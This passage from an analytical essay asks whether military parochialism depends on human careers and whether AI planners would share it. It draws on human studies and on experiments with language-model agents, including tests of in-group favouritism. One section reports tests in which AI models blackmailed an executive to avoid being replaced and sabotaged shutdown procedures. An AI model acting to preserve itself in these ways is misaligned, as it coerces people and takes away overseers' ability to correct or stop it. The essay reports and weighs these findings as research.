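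Parochial pressure could also come from officials below the chiefs. Lebovic's *Riding Waves or Making Waves?* (1994) divided US defence spending from 1981 to 1993 by service and type of weapon, and found that weapon budgets grew as programmes became more diverse. If lower-level officials created that pressure, comparing one chief with the next would not reveal it.

Rhodes thinks shared ideas explain the Navy's choices better than rival interests. He argues that changes in the fleet followed officers' ideas about naval war, above all those of Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval historian who taught that a strong battle fleet wins control of the sea. Aviators and surface officers who had absorbed the same idea would build similar fleets, so the Navy could overvalue carriers whichever branch was in charge. This would be parochialism without a career incentive if the idea led officers to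 value the fleet more than the national mission justified, and if they believed it for reasons other than their careers. Rhodes's data can't settle either point, because every chief had risen through a Navy that could reward Mahan's ideas.

### What executives notice

Officers may also recommend their own service because it is the one they notice most. In the classic experiment on this, reported in 1958, DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 executives from one large company a long account of a steel firm and asked each to name the most important problem facing it. The executives were on a training course, where the instructor had told them to think like the head of the company rather than like members of their own departments.

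Five of the six sales executives said the main problem was sales, but only five of the other 17 did. Four of the five production executives pointed to how the firm was organised, compared with four of the other 18. If the ten people who named sales had been picked at random from the 23 executives, at least five of them would have been sales executives only about 3 times in 100.

This comes close to a matched comparison. All the executives read the same file and had the same instructions, and the steel firm couldn't promote any of them. But they hadn't joined their departments at random, and they brought different knowledge to the case. Dearborn and Simon also scored only which problem each person named as most important, without establishing which one was. The sales executives may have been right, though they and the production executives could not all have been.

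The answers don't look much like attempts to win advantage. A sales executive gains nothing obvious by saying that a firm's worst problem is in sales. Three of the four accounting executives also named sales, and Dearborn and Simon noted that these three analysed product profitability in their jobs. Daily work seems to have shaped what the executives noticed more than loyalty to a department did. In an armed force, the same habit could lead an air planner to notice every task aircraft might perform and miss some that ships could do better.

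Later research made the effect look less dependable. James Walsh found little sign of it in a 1988 study of managers. In *The selective perception of managers revisited* (1997), Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues systematically repeated Walsh's study and Dearborn and Simon's, and traced the disagreement to differences in procedure. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when researchers encouraged them to list more. Dearborn and Simon had asked for only one, so they may have measured what came to mind first rather than what the executives could see.

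The links that Beyer and colleagues did find between experience and perception were mostly negative. They used the term "selective imperception" for this pattern, in which experience in an area was associated more with failing to notice certain things than with noticing that area's own problems. A field study by Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, reported that top executives' departmental experience had no effect on which changes they noticed outside their organisations.

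Attention is therefore a plausible but probably modest cause of parochialism, and its effect may be fairly easy to correct. A commander who asks for five options could get broader advice than one who asks for the best option. But an officer who was hiding the merits of a rival's plan to protect his career prospects would still have reason to hide them when asked for five options.

Experience also does little to help executives correct what they overlook. Starbuck and Milliken (1988) contrast them with baseball players, who see at once whether they have judged a pitch correctly. The results of an executive's decision may take years to appear and usually have several causes. Peacetime officers get even less feedback, since their plans may never be tested in war. But Starbuck and Milliken point out that two people can notice different things and both be right, so different perceptions aren't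 parochial in themselves.

A defender of the career explanation could argue that careers trained the executives' attention. Years of praise and promotion for good sales figures might teach a manager to look for sales problems everywhere. That may well be true of people, but the bias would then be a habit that could outlast the reward. Someone could also learn the same habit just by doing one kind of work all day.

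### What advisers know

Advisers also differ in what their jobs lead them to find out. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) studied 61 Cold War occasions, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, when a president and his advisers considered using force. He collected 5,404 statements by 176 speakers, mostly from memos to presidents and records of meetings that presidents attended. The speakers came from the State Department, the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the White House.

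Schub expected each department to bring different information. The Defense Department studies an adversary's forces, and the State Department studies its politics. To check, he classified 475 short texts as mainly military or mainly political and trained a computer program to sort the rest. In tests, the program's classification matched the human one 88 per cent of the time. Schub also counted words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". A program can't easily classify advice as aggressive or cautious, because sending conventional forces is the cautious choice if someone else has proposed nuclear weapons. So he read the documents himself to judge how aggressive the positions of civilian officials from State and Defense were.

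State Department officials talked more about politics than other advisers did, even in the same crisis. They also used more words expressing uncertainty, which made up 5.6 per cent of their text against 5.0 per cent for the others. Before the US intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Defense officials were confident that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island. A State Department official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still unclear.

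The departments' policy positions were much closer. Defense officials took the more aggressive line in 30 per cent of the crises and State officials in 25 per cent, with no real difference in the rest. The same officials could also switch positions. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird approved it. Three years later Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial targets in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers accepted it.

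That last comparison is less decisive than it sounds because it rests on only 33 cases, split about 18 to 15. If these were a random sample, Defense's true share of the more aggressive positions could plausibly be anywhere from just under 40 to just over 70 per cent, so Schub could have missed a moderate difference. Aggressiveness is also a rough measure of parochialism, because a department doesn't necessarily benefit from a war. And Schub suspects that departmental bias may be stronger outside crises, or at lower levels, where presidents watch less closely.

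In his explanation, career stakes restrain parochialism. Presidents choose their senior advisers, watch them closely in a crisis and can dismiss them for bad advice. A Secretary of Defense who wants to keep his job therefore has reason to tell the president what he thinks, whatever his department would prefer. A colonel whose own service decides his promotion has a different incentive.

The differences in advisers' information don't require ambition, though personal stakes may reinforce them. Schub notes that presidents expect advisers to stick to their specialties and may reprimand those who stray. But even an adviser with no fear of reprimand can report only what he knows. If a president hears mainly from the Defense Department, he will learn a lot about the enemy's tanks and rather little about whether the enemy's people will accept a new government, even if every adviser is honest. Schub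 thinks something like this happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when President Bush gave the State Department little say.

An adviser can have a lopsided picture without being parochial, since he may talk mostly about enemy tanks without asking for more of his own. The link between a lopsided picture and parochialism is stronger when advisers must choose between weapons. Suppose an air force planner knows ten good uses for aircraft and two for ships, while a naval planner knows the reverse. Each will sincerely recommend his own service's weapons, at least until they share what they know.

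### Uncertainty and the wish for control

Services may also favour their own weapons because they don't want to depend on anyone else's. The political scientist Barry Posen argues that organisations try to reduce uncertainty so that they can carry out their tasks reliably. His lecture notes, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, apply this to armed forces. Armies need air support at moments when a delay or mistake can kill people, but they usually have little influence over the air force that provides it. In 1944 American bombers supporting an attack in Normandy killed Leslie McNair, a senior US Army general. An Army officer who remembers that may want aircraft or rockets under Army control even if he isn't thinking about his next promotion.

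The same kind of arithmetic can describe this caution as well as a career stake. Suppose a planner's own service has an option worth 60 points to the mission and another service has one worth 70. He can't control the other service, so he takes 15 points off its option in case it fails to deliver. That leaves 55, so he recommends his own service's option.

The deduction is good judgement if the other service is that much less reliable. If both services are equally reliable, an outsider who controls neither would take 15 points off both options, leaving 45 and 55, and choose the second. The planner's preference for his own option would then be parochial, although nothing in his calculation refers to his rank or pay. This bias would be hard to distinguish from ambition, since a career gain worth 15 points would produce the same recommendation.

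The planner's motive for the deduction still matters. He has a career stake if he fears that his superiors will blame him when the other service fails, but not if he fears only that the operation will fail. Posen's account allows for both motives. He observes in his notes, as Van Evera does, that officers have only one buyer for their skills, and concludes that this gives them even stronger reasons than most employees to favour their organisation's size, wealth and autonomy. On that view, careers strengthen a tendency that other organisations already have.

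Armed forces also value settled doctrine because it lets people cooperate when they have little reliable information. Posen suggests that on the eve of war an agreed but poor doctrine may be better than none. This can keep an old doctrine in place despite new evidence against it. But a preference for settled doctrine doesn't automatically favour one service. When General William DePuy rewrote US Army doctrine in the 1970s, he decided that changing the Army was hard enough without changing the Air Force as well, so he left operations beyond an agreed line to the Air Force. His wish for less uncertainty led him to avoid a fight over missions that a general bent on expansion might have started.

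Uncertainty about civilian leaders may have a similar effect. In *Defense Policy and Doctrinal Insulation*, Miller (2005) examined a century of changes in US Army doctrine and found that foreign threats explained much of the change, especially in the first half of the Cold War. Towards the end of the Cold War, the Army increasingly used doctrine to protect itself from shifts in defence policy. Miller's evidence concerns the Army as an organisation, so it can't show whether individual officers wanted this protection for the Army's sake or their own.

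Jack Snyder, who studied the war plans of 1914, distinguishes motivated biases, which serve an interest, from cognitive biases, which come from the limits of human thinking. In one of his examples of motivated bias, as Miller summarises it, military leaders prefer elaborate offensive plans partly because civilians who can't understand them are less likely to interfere. Cognitive biases arise when planners face a problem too complex to solve, reduce it to a few familiar rules, and then interpret new evidence to fit those rules.

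Neither kind of bias has to involve a career. An officer can want his service to be free from interference because he thinks civilians will get soldiers killed. Cognitive bias can arise without any interest, but it becomes parochial only if the officer's simplifications leave out other services more often than his own. That seems likely for planners who have spent their lives in one service, though Snyder's 1914 cases don't separate its effect from that of the interests present at the same time.

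### Identity and culture

Members of a service may also have a strong idea of what the service is for. Morton Halperin used the term "organizational essence" for the dominant group's view of which missions and capabilities matter most. He argued that organisations will often accept a smaller budget to keep more control over their work. They may also neglect missions outside their essence, even ones that would bring in money. The US Air Force, led by combat pilots, long gave low priority to transporting the Army's troops.

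That behaviour is hard to explain if officers simply want their service to grow, since a smaller budget usually means fewer senior posts. The career explanation can be adjusted to fit. Combat pilots might oppose a larger transport fleet because it would create generals who had flown transports, and those generals might promote others like themselves. But we can't predict anything from the adjusted explanation until we know which group is dominant and what it values. Officers' idea of their service then explains much of the behaviour that the career explanation attributes to promotion.

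Officers who identify with their service can also see no conflict between its interests and the nation's. Rhodes notes that Allison thought parochialism might not be conscious. Officials, especially those who spend their careers in one organisation, come to believe that its health is "vital to the national interest". An officer who believes this would give the same advice if he lost his career prospects, even if his career had formed the belief.

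Armed forces have a practical reason to encourage such attachments, because they must keep people motivated through long periods of peace and patriotism alone may not be enough. Posen's lecture notes suggest that officers often find meaning in loyalty to a branch and to the weapons of its last great success, such as the horse, the tank or the piloted fighter. A cavalry officer might defend the horse because he loved the life that went with it. But he would also have had a career in the cavalry, and we can't tell from his opinions alone which mattered more.

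Elizabeth Kier's work on the British and French armies between the world wars raises a different problem for explanations based on interest. As Miller reports, she argues that both offensive and defensive doctrines can increase an army's autonomy, budget and prestige, so knowing that officers want those things doesn't reveal which doctrine they will prefer. In France, left-wing leaders wanted a conscript army because they feared a professional one, and in 1928 parliament cut conscripts' service to one year. Officers believed that soldiers with so little training couldn't carry out an offensive, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. Kier attributes this belief to the French army's culture, since other armies had thought short-service conscripts could attack.

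Miller finds this persuasive for France but doubts it applies to the United States, where the main parties have largely agreed about the army's role. The French case also shows culture shaping doctrine, which is broader than parochialism. A defensive doctrine built around conscripts had little obvious benefit for professional officers. Kier gives strong reason to think shared beliefs can change military advice without any career reward, but those beliefs won't necessarily favour the officers' own service.

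Experiments on group membership come closest to removing careers as a factor. In the early 1970s the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that their groups depended on a trivial test, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but actually assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided points, worth small amounts of money, between two other boys. He knew only their code numbers and groups, and he couldn't give himself points.

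Most boys gave more to members of their own group. Some choices also made them decide between getting more points for their group and keeping it ahead of the other. At one end of a typical scale, a boy in the chooser's group received 7 points and a boy in the other group received 1. At the other end, they received 19 and 25. The boys' decisions leaned towards keeping their group ahead, even when it received fewer points as a result.

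These groups had no ranks, promotions or shared history, and the boys chose anonymously, so they could hardly have been trying to impress anyone. But each boy also received points from others, so he might have favoured his own group because he expected its members to favour him. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues tested this explanation in 1993 by paying some participants a fixed amount that nobody else's choices could affect. Favouritism largely disappeared among those participants.

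If that result is right, belonging to a group may not be enough to produce favouritism, and people favour their group partly because they expect something back. That expectation is a personal stake, but it is very different from a military career and could exist in a force without promotion. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that favouritism requires a career than against the broader claim that it requires self-interest.

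These experiments also don't show that favouritism leads to parochial advice. Tajfel's boys had no common mission and no evidence about who deserved the points, so no division was objectively right. An officer who would give a colleague a few extra pence might still recommend another service's submarines if he could see that they would save lives. To show that group identity alone makes officers parochial, researchers would have to compare volunteers who were assigned to services at random, given the same evidence and asked to recommend a plan that would affect everyone equally. Even then, the result would show only that people can be parochial without careers, and experiments with AI agents would have to test whether they react to group membership in the same way.

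The table lists what each mechanism requires. Its answers on whether a mechanism requires human beings rest mainly on how the mechanism works, because all the evidence so far comes from people.

| Mechanism | Does it need a career? | Does it need a human being? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for favourable advice | Yes, when the reward is promotion, tenure or standing | No, but it needs an adviser that responds to rewards |
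| Selection by promotion boards | It needs a promotion system, but not ambitious officers | No, because other processes can also keep some advisers and drop others |
| Attention | No, although past rewards may train it | No, but it needs an adviser that overlooks some of the evidence |
| Information | No | No, a division of labour is enough |
| Uncertainty and autonomy | No, unless the adviser fears personal blame | No, but it needs an adviser that unduly discounts what its unit can't control |
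| Identity and culture | No, although long careers help to pass them on | Unclear, because an AI system would have to acquire them in some other way |
| In-group favouritism | No, although people may expect favours in return | Unclear from experiments on people |

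## The case that AI forces would lack these motives

An AI system that advised the Navy would have no post to lose, unlike Admiral Denfeld, who lost his after defending the Navy before Congress. It would draw no pay, hold no rank and never retire, and its operators could move it to the Army by changing a few lines of its instructions. Van Evera's account depends on officers having only one buyer for their skills, but a general-purpose model can plan both naval campaigns and supermarket deliveries. It also hasn't spent 30 years working with submariners whose good opinion it might want to keep.

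The case extends to some causes of parochialism that don't involve careers. Human planners know different things because they have worked in different services, whereas one model could bring the same knowledge to every planning staff. Human planners also discount help from other services when they can't be sure of getting it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that information can pass between AI agents almost instantly, and suggests that agents might make coordination much easier. An Army agent that could immediately check which Air Force aircraft were available would have less reason to seek separate aircraft for the Army.

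### Copies of one model in every post

The boldest version of the argument is about companies. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical future Google in which AI systems do every job. Copies of a single AI chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers, and a central copy absorbs what the others learn. The essay concludes that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem among its employees. Such a problem arises when someone delegates work to another person whose interests or information differ from their own. Copies that shared the same values would have no reason to hide information from each other.

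In an armed force staffed by copies of one AI model, the same model would have written both the Army's and the Navy's drafts of War Plan Orange. Both copies would have assessed an advance across the Pacific in the same way, so there would have been little reason to submit separate reports.

The essay puts only 25 per cent confidence in its own picture, parts of which fit an armed force badly. A firm's internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide. A peacetime army has no such measure, so a mistake shared by all the copies could go uncorrected for years. The essay also suggests that an automated firm might allocate money and computing power to its departments according to their performance. A department funded this way could gain from looking good even if nobody in it could win promotion.

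Copies of one model have the same abilities and habits, but they will have the same goal only if their instructions give them one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of two copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told to book the flight to Copenhagen. It is difficult to say whether both would be content with either booking or each would fight for its own itinerary. Agents that are unsure of each other's intentions would protect themselves, as people do. Two copies could end up in the same position if one were told to plan the fleet's campaign and the other the army's.

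Companies that sell military AI plan to staff headquarters with different kinds of agents rather than identical copies. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) set out the approach of Scale AI, a contractor that builds planning systems for the Pentagon. They expect the advantage to come from teams of specialised agents with different tools and reasoning engines. Scale has a commercial interest in that design, but if the Pentagon adopts it, agents will again differ in what information they have and what they detect.

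Dividing work among agents also creates problems that no individual agent has. According to *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026), groups of agents face familiar organisational problems, including how to coordinate specialised work and where to draw boundaries. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) describes how systems can fail when designers copy a human hierarchy and label agents "product manager" or "developer". The agents pass on instructions in ordinary language, which loses detail, and they lack the memory a human developer would use to notice that a new feature contradicts an earlier decision. The result is a "phantom bureaucracy" that fails even though there is no rivalry between its members.

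Poor memory might even make AI agents less parochial, since an agent that retains nothing from year to year can't hold a grudge over a past budget dispute or absorb its branch's traditions. But this protection depends on a weakness that developers have good reason to fix.

Experiments also show that a group of agents can behave worse than its members would alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single AI agents with groups of them, all without careers, on consultancy and software tasks. On average, the groups scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, and human raters judged their proposals less ethical. Single agents refused harmful requests more often. In a group, one agent drafted a proposal and others with different specialities improved it, so the agent that assembled the final version was less likely to refuse.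 The experiment measured ethics rather than parochialism, but it shows that an organisation's conduct can't simply be inferred from its members' motives.

### An adviser without interests

A more general argument starts from the standard theory of delegation, which the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out in 1976. In their account, differences of interest or information impose a cost on the principal:

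agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends on checking the agent, and bonding is what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour. Residual loss is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. Principals commonly pay human agents for results to align the agents' interests more closely with their own.

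*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that delegation to AI can cause residual loss without any conflict of interest. An agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved, because that satisfies the instructions as written. It may also act on information that the principal never saw and would have rejected. Incentive pay can't correct either error, so the remaining remedies are human review and limits built into the agent. If the argument is right, tying promotion to joint service, as the Goldwater-Nichols Act did, would have no effect on an AI planner.

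Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, apply the same theory to political advice. They write that a language model "has no interests in the relevant sense" and that its errors come from how its developers built it. They gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked each to infer the reasons for them. Another language model compared the answers with the official explanations and scored them from 1 to 5. The three best models averaged just over 4.6.

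The models did better on procedural changes and laws implementing European Union directives, which follow familiar templates, than on proposals with local political motives. Average scores were 4.53 for the easiest laws and 3.93 for a proposal to reserve funds for a particular religious institution. When the motives were local and political, the models gave plausible reasons that had no basis in fact. Lucau and Voicu attribute this to gaps in the training data rather than any political agenda.

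These results support the claim about how models err better than the claim that models have no interests. The models made more mistakes where they probably had less information, as expected from the argument from construction. But no model stood to gain from any answer, so the study assumed the second claim rather than testing it. The sample was also small, and the judging model tended to score longer answers higher.

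*From Social Brains to Agent Societies* takes the opposite view, that training gives a model its own utility function (a ranking of outcomes from better to worse), which will differ from those of many of its users. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues reported that large language models' choices in experiments were consistent enough to fit such a ranking. The two sides partly mean different things by "interests". A model may have nothing to gain from a larger navy and still rank plans that use ships above equally good plans that use tanks. A stable ranking like that would bias its advice even if nothing could be good or bad for the model itself.

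An adviser without interests would fit an old ideal of public service. The sociologist Max Weber compared a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine. But *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) notes that people can be held responsible only if they respond to reward and punishment. Schub's explanation of why US cabinet secretaries rarely argue their departments' line in a crisis depends on the secretaries responding in this way. An AI adviser with no stake in its post would lack this restraint on parochialism as well as one of its causes.

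### What military writers expect

Military writers make more modest claims. In *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*, Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), four officers from the US Navy, Air Force, Army and Marine Corps, expect AI tools to help planners produce more options, faster and from a wider range of perspectives, with less reliance on any one person's expertise. That could help a staff of pilots notice options that use submarines. But the officers don't claim that the tools would be impartial between services, and they want people to filter the results. They also suggest having the tools adopt a persona to predict how an enemy or a neutral country would react. The same tools could also be told to adopt the persona of a loyal naval officer.

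The idea closest to service-neutral planning is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon concept for linking forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. C4ISRNET's *Army AI helper would suggest actions in multidomain fights* says the aim is to connect any sensor to the best shooter. If an Army radar finds a target that a Navy ship can hit most effectively, the ship should fire. The article also describes an Army planning assistant that recommends actions after soldiers have set the objectives and priorities. If those priorities favoured the Army, the software's recommendations could too, even if it compared the services' weapons evenly.

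Other writers doubt that AI will remove people from military staffs. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues against what it calls the "myth of AI substitution". Better computers created new work for people, who had to design programs, build infrastructure and repair faults. In Vietnam, programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried military computers. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* predicts that armed forces will need more human judgement about what data to collect, what to predict and what decisions to take. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, sees little sign so far of a revolution in white-collar work at the Pentagon.

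The people who remain will still have careers and what Small Wars Journal's *AI is Not a Replacement for Your Staff. Or Your Therapist* (2026) calls "bureaucratic turf wars". CSET's *artificial intelligence meets bureaucratic politics* describes a 1948 meeting of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Key West, where the Air Force and Navy fought over nuclear bombers. The resulting agreement assigned each service its main functions, but the rivalry continued. If officers still decide what an AI planner is for, any parochial advice it gives could reflect their career interests, so a staff that mixes people and AI can't show whether parochialism requires human careers.

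### From no rank to no bias

The argument from absent motives often runs together four claims about an AI adviser: that it has no stake in rank, no stake in its unit's growth, no preferences at all, and no bias. The earlier calculation of when a career stake changes an officer's advice can show how they differ. With two more terms, an adviser recommends its own service's option, although the rival's is better for the mission, whenever

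Δp × V + G > w × (L − d)

As before, Δp × V is the career gain, L is the loss to the mission and w is the weight the adviser gives that loss. G is the value the adviser places on its own unit's growth, and d is the number of points by which it overrates its own service's option compared with the rival's.

An AI system without a career has no career gain, so the first term is zero. If it also has no stake in its unit's growth, G is zero too, and the condition becomes d > L. The system then recommends the worse option whenever its misjudgement exceeds the mission loss, as did the officer in the earlier example who honestly overrated his own service's option.

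An AI adviser with no preferences at all would also lack w, the weight given to the mission, and so would have no reason to recommend either option. Supporters of the argument therefore need a system whose only preference is for the mission to succeed. But if instructions or training can give a system that preference, they could also give it a preference for the fleet's success.

The table gives five invented advisers and shows which of the four claims is true of each.

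| Adviser | No stake in rank | No stake in its unit's growth | No preferences | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious officer who still gives honest advice | False | False | False | True |
| AI agent that follows an instruction to enlarge the fleet | True | False | False | False |
| AI agent that cares only about the mission but overrates ships | True | True | False | False |
| AI agent that cares only about the mission and judges well | True | True | False | True |
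| Spreadsheet that understates the cost of ships | True | True | True | False |

An adviser with no preferences can have no stake in rank or growth, because a stake is a preference about what happens to oneself or one's unit. But an agent may lack both stakes and still prefer that the mission succeed. An agent with no stake in rank may also have a stake in growth, like the one instructed to enlarge the fleet. Even an adviser with no preferences can be biased, as in the spreadsheet example. Knowing that an AI system has no rank therefore helps very little in judging whether its advice will be fair.

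### Continued deployment as a career

Even the first claim is open to objection, because a model might act to avoid replacement. Continued deployment could then influence its advice much as tenure influences an officer's. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model handled the company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. In that version of the test, the company's aims also conflicted with the model's assigned goal, so the model might have been protecting its task. But some models resorted to blackmail even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal.

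Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran a simpler test the same year. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

Critics replied that the scenarios were contrived. The blackmail test presented the model with a threat, a secret and very few options besides blackmail, and Anthropic itself acknowledged that the set-up was artificial. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that o3 had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they told o3 that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. That suggests o3 was trying to complete its task rather than to survive. That motive doesn't explain the blackmail by models whose replacements would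 have pursued the same goal.

Results for newer models are mixed. Anthropic reported in 2026 that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had used blackmail in its test. The improvement may be real, but newer models may also recognise the test, which has become famous. Other researchers reported that year that several recent models had interfered with shutdown procedures to keep a different model running.

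None of these tests measured advice about military budgets or missions. For continued deployment to work like a career, a model would have to connect its own survival with the success of one service. That could happen if the Navy decided whether to keep the model and preferred advice that favoured ships. The connection would be weaker if every service used the same model, because copies would keep running elsewhere even after the Navy dropped it. A model that cared only about the survival of its type would then have little reason to favour the Navy, though one that cared about its own running copy still might.

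### What the case predicts in a matched comparison

If parochialism requires career motives that AI lacks, a model instructed to serve the whole mission should give ships the same share of the budget whether researchers label it an Army or a Navy adviser, apart from random variation. If single answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points around their average, researchers could usually measure the gap to within about three points with 100 runs under each label, so a 15-point gap like the one in the earlier example would be obvious.

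The advice could be wrong even if the gap were zero. Suppose the best share for ships is 50 per cent and the model recommends 60 under either label. Both answers are ten points too high, so comparing them shows no difference. This isn't parochialism, because the Army's adviser is biased against its own service, but it could do more harm than a dispute between rival staffs. When the Army and Navy submitted separate reports in the 1930s, their superiors could at least see that they disagreed.

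Researchers could test the objection about deployment by repeating the comparison after telling the model that it will be replaced if its unit's budget shrinks. If the argument from absent motives is right, the gap will stay at zero. A gap that appeared only under this threat would suggest that continued deployment was acting as a career incentive. If the gap appeared without any threat, and the model wasn't treating the label as an instruction to argue for its unit, then some form of parochialism would not require a career.

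## How language-model agents behave when assigned to a group or an office

Researchers have tested parts of the prediction that relabelling an AI system won't change its advice. They assigned language-model agents to groups, or gave them offices to represent, and measured whether the agents favoured their own side.

### What a group label does

Chen (2026) ran about 4,400 small societies of agents on fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*. In the core experiments, Chen split eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and reshuffled the names so that neither carried any meaning. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It could see a log of what it had given and received, and which group everyone belonged to.

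After the tenth round, each agent made a series of separate decisions under conditions that differed in only one respect, such as whether it could see the labels or the log. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to a member of its own group minus the points it gave to a member of the other, and calculated two effects:

label effect = favouritism with labels − favouritism without labels (no log in either case)

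history effect = favouritism with labels and the log − favouritism with labels alone

In one version of the task, the agent was told that it could not keep any points, as in Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys. GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had a label effect of 6.2 points in this version, which corresponds to a split of about 8 to 2. In the other version, the agent could keep any points it did not give away, and the model's label effect fell to 1.8. Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect of more than 3 points in the first version, and their median fell from about 6 points in that version to about 2 in the second.

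The wording of the free version explains some of the difference. When Chen deleted only the statement that the agent would receive nothing, the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. Chen concludes that a free choice between two groups encourages a model to play the role of a group member. The result also counts against the explanation that people favour their own group because they expect favours in return. Telling an agent that it would receive nothing should have weakened that expectation, but it made extreme splits more common.

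Some of the fall also occurred because agents had fewer points left to give. Without a log, most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points on average, and an agent that keeps eight has only two left to favour anyone with. In one check, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. If they were impartial when they couldn't see the labels, they divided the other six points about 4.3 to 1.7, giving 72 per cent to their own group. When giving didn't reduce their own points, the split was 8 to 2, or about 80 per cent to their own group. Having to give up their own points may therefore have made agents much less generous without making them much less partial. The sacrifice also existed only within the game, because a language model has nothing to spend points on.

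### How agents learn to take sides

When giving left an agent with less for itself, what it had seen in the game affected its favouritism more than its group label did. The log of the game raised favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. On most models, the effect grew with the number of rounds before levelling off. Thirteen models also favoured strangers who carried their group's label but had not played the game.

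To find out what the agents were responding to, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. Some showed each group favouring its own members, some showed everyone dividing the points equally, and some showed the agent's own group favouring the other. The table gives results for six models in points out of ten. Giving was free in the first column of figures and had a cost in the rest.

| Model | Label effect, giving free | Label effect, giving costly | History effect, real log | Favouritism after a log of groups favouring themselves | After a log of equal shares | After a log of own group favouring the other |
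|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

After seeing a log of equal shares, all eighteen models showed favouritism of between 0 and 1.6 points. After seeing a log in which their own group favoured the other side, every model also favoured the other side. Agents with a fixed loyalty to their group would not have done this.

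After playing real rounds, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, the impartiality that the argument from absent motives predicts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split them evenly. But when given an invented log in which each group favoured itself, Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group too. Chen explains Astra's earlier fairness by noting that every copy began with an even split, so the copies had only even splits to imitate. Opus, by contrast, copied generosity to the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own.

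Chen calls Astra a "pure conformist", but Astra may have favoured its group partly to repay individuals. When each group favours itself, an agent's colleagues have also been generous to it personally. To separate conformity from repayment, Chen wrote another log in which the groups still favoured themselves, but one colleague had treated the agent badly and one outsider had treated it well. Astra favoured the outsider by 7.5 points. Ten other OpenAI models also favoured the outsider, and only the four smallest sided with their own group.

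An AI planner could repay personal favours without favouring the Navy as a whole, so its decisions about strangers, to whom it owes nothing, are better evidence of group bias. Chen scripted an agent's transfer to another group, then asked it to divide points between a stranger from its old group and one from its new group. Fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the stranger with the new group's label. This supports the claim that operators could make an AI adviser favour the Army instead of the Navy by changing its instructions. However, five models, including Astra, continued to favour former colleagues who had treated them well, so an adviser that kept its memory might not lose all its bias towards its old service.

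The records agents find when they join a staff could therefore strongly affect how they behave. Copies of Astra that started with no history might treat each other evenly, but copies that joined an existing headquarters would read its files. The files on War Plan Orange show Army and Navy planners backing their own services' strategies year after year, and an agent that imitated them could continue the dispute. Chen didn't test agents on such files, so this is only a prediction.

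The officers who wrote those files had careers, so careers may still be the source of the bias in copied disputes. But that doesn't explain the real rounds of Chen's game, where the agents had no earlier dispute to copy and most models began to take sides based on labels alone. The models did learn from text written by people, but people also write about loyalty to families, schools and football teams, so a model could have learned group loyalty without learning anything about promotion.

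### Factions in cooperative games

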